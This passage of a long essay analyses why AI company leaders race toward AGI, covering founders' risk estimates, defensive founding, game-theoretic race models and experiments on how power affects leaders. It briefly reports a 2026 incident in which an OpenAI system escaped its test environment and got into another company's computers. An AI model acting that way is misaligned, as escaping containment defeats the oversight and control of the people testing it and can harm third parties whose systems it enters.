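Amodei's reasons for continuing are different. He told Fortune (2025) that his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years, which taught him how much harm delay can do. *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that he also believes Anthropic's work makes a catastrophe less likely. That belief matters because the published figure is the total risk, whereas a founder is responsible only for the difference their company makes. A leader who put the risk at 27% without the company and 25% with it would not, by their own estimate, be gambling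 with anyone's life, though they might be overconfident about the company.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the figures. They imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, ignores engineers' letters about the retaining walls, and puts the chance of any trouble at 20%. To them, that sounds like the kind of number people give when they can't deny a risk but don't want to worry anyone. A leader could therefore give an alarming figure and still be far too optimistic.

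Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some leaders don't feel what they say. One of their examples is a quip that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime, which Afifi-Sabet (2026) attributes to Altman in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*. They find no grief or horror in the quip, and guess that anyone who says such a thing wants to sound visionary and unworried. In September 2026 Altman told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, and that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop development. Yudkowsky and Soares also criticise Amodei for smiling while giving his estimate. Amodei has defended calm in general, telling Chang that people who make such decisions should understand the risk but keep their composure, as a surgeon does.

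If these replies are right, no estimate could count against the optimism account, because a low one shows optimism and a high one shows either a lowball guess or a belief that the speaker doesn't feel. Nobody knows the true risk, so nobody can show that 10–25% is an underestimate in the way that an engineer could check the contractor's 20%. The figures are also public statements by people with something to sell, which makes them easier to fake than what leaders do when the evidence changes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, many people took it for either a blunder or "fear marketing" before the company's stock market listing.

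### What better evidence of danger should do

If leaders race because they underrate the danger, better evidence of it should make them slow down. Leaders who race for power might continue anyway, since a person can want control of AGI however dangerous it is. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist whom Bostrom and colleagues discuss, is a good example of someone who acted on evidence. He helped start Britain's bomb project because he feared a German atomic bomb, and he left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

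The prediction holds only for honest mistakes. In the unilateralist's curse, errors are random, and an actor who learns the true value of the action stops. Yudkowsky and Soares describe people who talked themselves into optimism, and such people can be stubborn. One of their examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and kept promoting huge doses of vitamin C despite the evidence.

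Events in 2026 provided something like a test of this case. An OpenAI system escaped its test environment and got into another company's computers. Altman called this the company's biggest single wake-up call (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026), and OpenAI paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Altman also ruled out a stock market listing that year because OpenAI had too much safety work to do.

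Amodei's explanation for the change largely fits the optimism account. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that preventing harm required slowing the growth of AI's abilities as well as investing in safety. But his published estimate of the risk of catastrophe had barely moved since 2023. Either the bad news roughly cancelled out the good, or the decisions never depended on the estimate.

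Leaders also had other reasons to call for a slowdown that week. Coxon's resignation post had drawn more than 110 million views, and members of Congress wanted to act. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls for a slowdown were "another bid for regulatory capture".

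A sensible power-seeker would also worry about AI escaping, because an AI that its makers can't control gives them no power. Slowing down therefore distinguishes an optimist from a power-seeker only if it requires the leader to give up something a power-seeker would keep. A joint slowdown that keeps every company in its place requires little such sacrifice. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Amodei argued that an international speed limit on self-improving AI would give up "relatively little strategic advantage". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies would set the rules for everyone.

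Giving outsiders the power to block a company's decisions is a better test. Amodei moved in that direction in June 2026, when he proposed a law that would allow the deployment of models to be blocked if outside assessment found them unacceptably risky (Good Morning America, 2026). In September he committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, without waiting for rivals to do the same. Both steps fit the optimism account better than the power account, though access lets evaluators see problems but gives them no power to intervene, and a proposed law imposes no burden on a company until it passes.

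Even if most leaders responded to the evidence, the race might continue. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, also from the supplement, predicts that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, because any one actor can block a step that requires everyone's cooperation. If a slowdown were worth +1 and needed all ten companies in the earlier example, each company would have a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, and there would be an 82% chance that at least one refused.

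## The founders' case: entering the race to stop someone worse

Founders who believe that AGI has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe usually justify building it by arguing that AGI is coming anyway, and that someone worse will get there first unless they do. Defensive founding means starting an AI company mainly to stop a less trusted one from reaching AGI first.

Altman made this case to Musk in an email on 25 May 2015, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI that would be owned by a nonprofit on the world's behalf and would "aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

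### What careful people could do at the front

If Altman was right that nobody could stop AGI, a careful person who stays out of the race doesn't prevent it and leaves the field to less careful people. Joining lets that person do some useful things that are hard to do from outside.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need to do safety research on frontier models as a major reason for the company's existence. The most serious problems may appear only when AI is close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic also expected that if such models turned out to be very dangerous, only people working with them could produce convincing evidence of the danger. Universities can't easily do this work because it requires so much computing power. As early as June 2017, Sutskever told Musk that the smallest computing cluster able to compete had become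 10 to 100 times larger.

Another reason to enter the race is influence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to have, and explains why the company builds a technology it considers so dangerous. It calls this "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. It adds that commercial success gives Anthropic more say over policy and industry norms. Governments that need advice about the newest models will probably turn to the people who train them.

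The "someone worse" can also be a country. In *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*, Pillay quotes Amodei as saying in early 2025 that almost every decision felt "balanced on the edge of a knife", because building too fast risked losing control of AI and building too slowly risked letting authoritarian countries win.

Anthropic acknowledged in its 2023 statement that this approach had risks. It said that safety research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier.

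### A chain of distrust

The New York Times interviewed more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs for *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), its account of these companies. According to the article, the people most worried about AI are among the most determined to build it, and they justify their ambition by believing that "they alone" can keep it safe.

DeepMind's founders believed that understanding the risks of AGI made them uniquely able to protect the world. Musk invested to stay close to the technology, but lost any say when Google bought the company. In July 2015 he quarrelled with Google's Larry Page, who was content to let humans and machines compete and the best side win. By February 2016 Musk was writing that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". But Hassabis was more interested in curing diseases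 and making scientific discoveries, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, and DeepMind's founders had made an independent ethics board a condition of the sale.

OpenAI was meant to counter one company's dominance. In an early interview that the Future of Life Institute reproduced, Altman argued that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, but nothing could counteract a single AI a billion times more powerful than everything else. The accompanying commentary objected to the discussion of who would "use" such an AI. That objection applies to any AI company founded to stop someone worse, because a developer's good intentions don't help much if nobody can control AGI.

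Amodei thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial because of its 2019 deal with Microsoft. Five people told the Times that he and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out, and left when that failed. Anthropic denied this. ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a fuller version of the Times article, quotes its spokeswoman as saying that the co-founders did not try to remove Altman and negotiated their departure on mutually agreeable terms. Anthropic later accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

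Musk announced xAI in July 2023 after accusing OpenAI and Google of ignoring AI's risks to humans, and promised a "good AGI" as the alternative, The Tribune reported. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but didn't think that was realistic, so he would "grow an AI in a good way" (NBC San Diego, *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*). He meant a maximally curious AI, which he said would favour humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence. Anyone who doubts that theory has little reason to think xAI is safer than OpenAI or Google.

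Safe Superintelligence is a less clear case. Before starting the company, Sutskever had tried to have Altman dismissed, but the founders wanted to avoid the distraction of selling products, which is an objection to how AI companies work in general.

The reporters' phrase "they alone" is stronger than what most of the founders said. Altman wanted someone other than Google to win, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude refers to safety-focused "labs" in the plural. A founder who enters the race to stop someone worse only has to claim to be safer than whoever would otherwise win, which is much easier to defend than claiming to be the only safe person in the world.

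### What entry gains and costs

The founder's case depends heavily on their opinion of themselves, as an invented example shows. Suppose a founder thinks the existing companies would have a 20% chance of misusing AGI, and their own company a 2% chance. If starting the company gives the founder a 25% chance of winning the race and leaves the rivals with 75%, the total risk of misuse falls by 4.5 percentage points, from 20% to 15.5% (0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 2%).

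Against this the founder has to set the danger that an extra competitor adds by making everybody hurry. In general:

net benefit = *s* × (*r* − *f*) − *c*

Here *s* is the chance of winning that shifts to the founder, *r* is the rivals' risk of misuse, *f* is the founder's, and *c* is the added risk from racing. With the numbers above, entry makes the world safer only if *c* is below 4.5 percentage points. An outsider who puts the risk of misuse at 20% for every company, including the new one, sees no benefit from changing who wins, only the added risk from racing.

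Suppose *c* is 3 points, so that the founder expects a net benefit of 1.5. Fairly small mistakes are enough to reverse the result:

- The founder may be less trustworthy than they think. If the true figure for their company is anything above 8% instead of 2%, entry does harm.
- The new company may take its chance of winning from the wrong rival. If one rival has a misuse risk of 30% and an equally strong one has 10%, taking all 25 points from the first gains 7 points, but taking them from the second gains only 2. Founders who leave a fairly careful company, and bring its most careful staff with them, may mostly be weakening the better rival.
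- AGI may not have been inevitable. If there was a 10% chance that nobody would have built it, the original risk was 18%. A founder whose entry removes that chance raises the total to 18.5%.

Nobody can measure *c*, but the founders' emails suggest where it comes from. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. In December Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By July 2017 Sutskever's list of what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI included the best AI results every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". A nonprofit couldn't pay for that for long. Altman testified in 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money, according to Axios'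 *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

Metz and colleagues report that Google also rushed, scrambling to release its own chatbot after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI had been founded to keep Google from building AGI first, but its launch made Google move faster. Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Pillay of several cases in which AI teams had to cut corners to launch before a competitor.

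Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic reply that safety and capability don't inherently conflict. According to Fortune (2026), more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time, though their lapses can do more damage. If the executives are right, *c* could be small. But their argument would cover only the models' behaviour, and a company can still skip tests on a model that behaves well on average.

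### When several founders reason the same way

The argument can be right for the first founder who uses it and wrong for the fifth. Suppose several people start companies one after another. Each newcomer gets a 25% chance of winning, which reduces the existing companies' chances proportionally, and adds 3 percentage points of racing risk. For simplicity, the two kinds of risk are added together.

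| Defensive founders | Misuse risk if each really is at 2% | Added racing risk | Total | Total if each is really at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 3 | 18.5% | 23% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 6 | 18.1% | 26% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 9 | 18.6% | 29% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 12 | 19.7% | 32% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 15 | 21.3% | 35% |

If all the founders are as careful as they believe, the first two make the world safer and the third starts to make it more dangerous. After five, the world is in more danger than if none of them had started a company, even though each was sincere and judged their own company correctly. Each misjudged the others, rating all the existing companies at 20%, including those that other careful people had started for the same reason, and so expected a gain of 4.5 points. A third founder who knew the true figures would have expected a gain of only 2.5 points, too little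 to offset the harm of adding another company, and would have done better to join one of the first two.

Each new company can also give the next founder a reason to start another. OpenAI set out to keep AGI from Google, and eight years later Musk cited both companies as reasons for starting xAI.

Only the difference between *r* and *f* counts in the formula, so someone who rates the rivals at 40% and themselves at 22% has as much reason to start a company as someone who says 20% and 2%, even though the first person trusts their own company less. Defensive founding therefore selects for people who trust themselves much more than they trust others. They may be right to, or they may be overconfident or simply suspicious, but none of this requires a desire for power.

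### Telling a steward from a power-seeker

A reluctant steward would rather nobody had to make decisions about AGI but takes the job because the other candidates look worse, while a power-seeker wants the job. Both will say that AGI is coming anyway, that their rivals can't be trusted, and that their own company has to stay at the front.

Altman's plan of 24 June 2015 shows how hard it is to tell from founders' words whether they want to limit power or hold it. The plan described AI for "individual empowerment" as the safest future, and proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide what that meant in unclear cases. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The plan can be read as a handful of rich men appointing themselves to decide for everybody, or as a check on power, since it gave the decision to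 five people instead of one and Altman wanted whoever ran the research team kept off the board.

Musk's record is open to the same two readings. In the same year that he launched xAI, but before the launch, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, which said that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" (Fortune (2023)). At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk's safety fears grew whenever someone else was in charge (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). Musk testified that he had wanted OpenAI to be a nonprofit because he was concerned about safety and didn't want companies like Google to control AI alone. He said that the majority stake he discussed in 2017 would have shrunk quickly as investors joined, and conceded that xAI carries the same safety risk as any other for-profit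 AI company (Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026)). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said she suspected that many people "do not want to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands".

As with calls for a slowdown, an action distinguishes a steward from a power-seeker only if the power-seeker would lose more by taking it. Suppose that a reputation as a steward is worth 10 units to either kind of founder, because it attracts staff, investors and goodwill. Each would lose 1 unit by writing an essay about AI risk, so both write one, and readers can't tell from the essay which kind of founder wrote it. By giving outsiders a binding veto, the steward might lose 3 units and the power-seeker 15, so only the steward would do it.

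AI companies have sometimes given up money or a commercial lead in ways that don't clearly show whether they were motivated by safety or power. DeepMind's founders turned down a bigger payout from Facebook because it wouldn't accept their conditions, which included a ban on military use. That suggests they cared about something besides money, but the conditions would also have preserved some of their influence, though the ethics board met only once. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it, which gave rivals a head start with the public. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave people the impression that the company would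 not push the frontier, and then it did.

It cost Anthropic more to refuse terms that would have let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. Rivals accepted the terms. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company had warned investors of significant reputational harm and lost or delayed sales, regardless of how the court case ended. The refusal is good evidence against simple greed but weaker evidence about power, because it let Anthropic keep control over how Claude is used.

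Building AI that will disobey its own maker is stronger evidence of a founder's motives, because it would greatly hinder a founder planning a takeover with obedient AI but barely affect one who meant to be a steward. Askell and colleagues write that Claude should act ethically even where that means departing from Anthropic's guidelines, and that supporting human oversight does not mean blind obedience, "including towards Anthropic". However, their document covers only Anthropic's general-access models. The company also has models for specialised uses that don't fully fit the document, and a private model would be the obvious choice for a takeover.

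A defensive founder could also say in advance what would make them stop. Others could then check whether they did, as Rotblat did when he left the Manhattan Project. In his first email, Altman named Google as the danger but gave no condition for closing the new project. Companies that reason this way may never find the right time to slow down, because slowing down alone always helps someone they trust less. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow frontier development unless the whole industry did.

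The hardest case is a founder who sincerely believes the 2% and 20% figures. This founder has good reason to refuse a veto to anyone they rate at 20%, and will hold on to control as firmly as a power-seeker would. But a founder who is safer than the average rival is not necessarily safer than everyone else. A founder who is a steward should be able to name some outsiders whose veto they would accept, and to give those outsiders a veto that the founder can't revoke.

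## The case that competition matters more than character

A founder who wants to be a steward and one who wants to rule can both end up raising billions, hiring from rivals and refusing to slow down alone. Perhaps the race leaves them little choice, and almost anyone who took over one of these companies would soon behave the same way. The structural version of this view is that rivals and investors dictate what a leader does, while the psychological version is that power changes the leader.

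### A race between identical teams

The structural version of this argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper published at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper models *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *m*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

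A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*m*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

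*s* = *m* ÷ (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if this comes to more than 1

With *m* set to 1, the risk of disaster is:

| | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

Knowing more about rivals can raise the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *m* still at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams can see each other's capability, because a team with a close rival knows it has to cut corners to stay ahead.

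Leaders' preferences enter the model only through enmity, which is the same for every team, so the model can't show what happens when one leader is more reckless than the rest. Preferences still matter in the model, since halving every team's enmity removes the danger in the two-team race. The formula also gives the same level of safety whether leaders dread a rival's victory because they want to rule or because they fear the rival would misuse AI.

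### When winning is worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models the race as a contest between firms with limited resources. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

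The paper also identifies a critical market size above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms still race when the market is larger than this.

An invented example, much simpler than the paper's model, shows how this can be rational. Suppose someone is certain to build AGI. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and doom is worth -5 to every firm, whoever causes it. The risk of doom is 12% with two firms and rises by 2 percentage points with each extra firm.

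| Firms | Risk of doom | Expected value of winning | Expected value if a rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | +0.28 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 14% | +0.16 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 16% | +0.04 | −0.80 |
| 5 | 18% | −0.08 | −0.90 |
| 6 | 20% | −0.20 | −1.00 |

In this example, the critical number of firms is four. With five, even the winner has an expected loss, but the firms that lose the race do much worse. A firm that drops out leaves the other four running a 16% risk, which gives it an expected loss of 0.80. If it stays, it has a one in five chance of the prize, and its expected loss is about 0.74. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI, but no firm can bring that about by leaving.

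Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain how the head of an AI company can warn about AGI in public and spend billions on building it. Bueno de Mesquita added that such leaders may support regulation even if they aren't public-spirited, because rules for everyone relieve the pressure on each of them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model, and calls the conditions in which firms invest at an expected loss the "suicide region".

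The NBER paper's account does not include the personality of chief executives. The effect of giving each firm more resources depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size, so the arrival of a competitor could make the same management safer or more dangerous.

### What happens when leaders differ

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by a co-author of the NBER paper, models players who want different things. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own version of a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, but the risk of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted version. A player who is more careful than the most careless rival therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. So all the players settle on the same level of restriction, and the most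 reckless player alone determines which levels are possible.

For two companies, if the risk rises in proportion to how far they loosen restrictions, the safest stable outcome has this risk of catastrophe:

risk = 1 ÷ [1 + 4(1 + *v*/2) ÷ (*av*)]

Here *v* is the value of winning to the more reckless leader, as a fraction of the harm a catastrophe would do, and *a* measures how decisive a small advantage is. A company that takes 10% more risk than its rival wins 57% of the time when *a* is 3 and 95% of the time when *a* is 30.

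If both leaders value winning a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe and *a* is 3, the risk is about 7%. If one of them is replaced by somebody who values winning half as much as avoiding catastrophe, the risk rises to 23%. The other leader loosens restrictions to match, even though their values haven't changed. An outsider would see two companies behaving identically and might well conclude that character makes no difference, when one leader's character had determined how both behaved. Selection could therefore raise the risk by letting through just one very reckless leader.

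Competition has a large effect of its own, though. With two cautious leaders, raising *a* from 3 to 30 takes the risk from 7% to 42%. If small advantages are decisive enough, everyone takes the greatest possible risk, however little they care about winning. (Polborn also finds that two rivals are usually worse than many, the opposite of the later NBER result, so claims about the ideal number of companies depend heavily on the model.)

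Polborn's example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who feared that an atomic bomb might set off the oceans or the atmosphere. At first he thought living under the Nazis would be better than taking any such risk. He later set a limit on the risk of about three in a million, and the project went ahead after calculations put the danger slightly lower. Polborn calls such a precise bound "pure fantasy". Compton seems to have been conscientious, so the case is some evidence that a race can weaken good intentions.

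Competition doesn't always lead to racing, even between selfish firms. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) compared two strategies for a pair of profit-seeking companies that a disaster would put out of business: race at full speed, or pause whenever AI gets too far ahead of safety. Only racing is stable when the hazard is low, and only pausing is stable when it is high. In between, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* likewise argues that a mutual pause can be the only stable outcome at some odds of doom, especially if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe.

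Character can still matter under these results. Leaders act on the hazard they perceive, so two optimists may race where two pessimists would pause. Fudenberg and Koh also find that patience favours pausing, and concern for losses outside the company would too. In the middle range, a leader whom rivals trust might change the outcome.

A leader who slows down alone probably achieves much less than a rule that all companies follow. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three identical companies going from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts. When they race, they take 18 months, a starting assumption Gan took from the AI Futures Project. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the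 others slow down only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a company could get rivals to follow if its commitment is credible.

### Borrowed power

A chief executive who wanted to slow down would also have to keep the job. Much of these leaders' power comes from investors, business partners and staff, who can withdraw it. Altman needs all three groups. Hassabis ran a division of Alphabet. Amodei has relied on money from Amazon and Google. Musk is less dependent on others than they are because he holds a majority of the votes at SpaceX, but he still needs capital from people who expect growth.

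Staff and investors can have more power than a board. After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, pressure from both groups helped bring him back within days. They might not have done as much for a chief executive who had proposed halving the company's research.

Leaders' dependence on investors is usually an argument that competition matters more than character, but it can also support the argument that the race selects for certain kinds of leaders. If the fear of dismissal keeps every leader racing, their characters hardly matter. If a few leaders slow down anyway and lose their jobs, the race is selecting among the people already in charge by removing those who resist it. The two are hard to tell apart because investors don't have to dismiss anyone when the threat alone keeps leaders racing.

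Staff can also use their leverage to slow a company down. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and other senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary.

### September 2026: asking someone else to slow the race

The requests became more urgent in September. On the 6th, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and said OpenAI would hold back on its own where necessary.

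Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, even though he did not think greatly speeding up such research was right for the field as a whole. A firm in the NBER model is in almost exactly the same position.

Two days later, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who stayed, backed Coxon's warning but said Anthropic was trying its best. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If Hubinger is right, good intentions have not been enough to get Anthropic out of the race.

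Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay his rivals endorsed on 12 September, that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks more acute. But he also wrote, in a passage Berkowitz quoted, that democracies could slow down only as far as US companies' lead over Chinese ones allowed. Researchers were appealing to their companies, and the companies to the government, but Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had already told reporters that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

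Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that market incentives were to blame and that an unregulated race was likely to produce the worst outcomes. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race. Axios quoted an X post by Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who wrote that technology companies had long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

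If Bores is right about the lobbying, competition only partly explains it. Competition explains why a company won't accept a costly restriction that its rivals don't face, but a state's audit law would bind its American rivals too. A company might still object that such a law was badly drafted or gave foreign competitors an advantage.

Amodei himself doesn't think competition decides everything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argued that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. The head of an AI company has an obvious interest in believing that. But companies under similar pressure have made different choices, as when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and its rivals accepted them. They have differed less in how fast they build AI.

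### What power does to the person who holds it

Even without much outside pressure, the job itself might make ordinary people more like the current leaders. Experiments can test this fairly cleanly by assigning power at random, so that a greater desire for power can't explain why the powerful differ from everyone else.

*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) tested how power affects leaders in games played for real money. The games were variants of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum and the others have no say. Leaders could choose a division that increased their own payment but reduced the group's total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders did this more often when they had more followers or more freedom in choosing the payments. The second study followed 240 participants over repeated rounds.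 Those who had scored higher on honesty beforehand made fewer selfish decisions at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. The most corrupt leaders had both a lot of power and high natural testosterone.

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, found that the effect of power depends on a person's moral identity, meaning how central being fair, caring and generous is to their idea of themselves. In their experiment, 102 students wrote about either a time when they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool, knowing that it would run out if people took too much. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a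 strong one took about 5.5.

This supports the reply that power reveals character more than it corrupts it. The two kinds of student behaved alike when they had little power, and differed only when they felt powerful. If leaders behave like these students, colleagues and investors could have trouble spotting the dangerous ones before they are in charge. But Bendahan and colleagues' finding is evidence that power does corrupt, because honesty at the start gave no lasting protection.

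Neither experiment deserves great confidence, because related findings have failed when other researchers repeated them with more people. Carney, Cuddy and Yap (*Power Posing*, 2010) had 42 people hold either expansive or cramped postures, and reported that 86% of those in expansive postures then took a gamble, compared with 60% of those in cramped ones. Ranehill, Dreber and colleagues (*Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing*, 2015) repeated the test with 200 people. People in expansive postures said they felt more powerful, but they did not take more risks. Carney later wrote that she no longer believed the effect was real.

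Another failed replication involves a method closer to that of DeCelles and colleagues. Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006), in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, asked 57 students to recall having power or lacking it, and then to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Of those who recalled having power, 33% drew the E so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of those who recalled lacking it. This suggested that power makes people ignore other points of view. Ebersole and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, found no such effect among more than 2,000 students.

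The money games are more convincing than the writing exercises because their leaders controlled other people's pay. But controlling a few strangers' earnings for an hour is very different from running a company for ten years, with flattery, wealth and subordinates who have learned not to object. The effect on real chief executives could be much larger, or it could be smaller because directors, journalists and courts watch them much more closely than anyone watches students in a laboratory.

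### How to tell pressure from selection

The best evidence against the psychological version would be old emails and former colleagues' accounts of how a leader behaved before taking charge. Amodei and Sutskever are more useful cases than Altman and Musk because both worked under other people at OpenAI before running their own companies. Altman already headed the start-up investor Y Combinator when OpenAI began, and Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX, so power could have changed either of them before they became involved with AGI.

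If competition shapes a company's conduct more than its leader's character does, that conduct should stay much the same when the leader changes and the competition doesn't. Safe Superintelligence kept to its plan of not selling products when Sutskever succeeded Gross in 2025, but this is weak evidence about competition because Sutskever had helped make the plan. Boards also generally choose a successor in much the same way as they chose the previous leader, so conduct may stay the same because the new leader is similar to the old one.

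Research on ordinary companies gives mixed results. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed executives who moved between firms and found that they took their investing and borrowing habits with them. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) found that company policy changed no more than usual after chief executives left for reasons their companies had not chosen, such as death or illness. Policy changed unusually sharply after forced departures, but a board that dismisses its chief executive often wants a new policy anyway.

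The most informative case would be an AI company whose leader left suddenly and was replaced by someone from outside the circle around OpenAI. If safety spending and the pace of releases changed within months, the previous leader's character probably mattered. If they then drifted back over several years under the same competition, the job was probably changing the successor. If they never changed, competition would be the most likely explanation.

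## Are company founders unusual, and do their traits help them win?

Researchers have studied the founders of ordinary companies since at least the 1960s, and their results give some idea of who starts companies, which founders last, and what they give up to stay in charge. Most of this work is about risk, confidence and ambition, and very little is about power.

### Do founders like risk?

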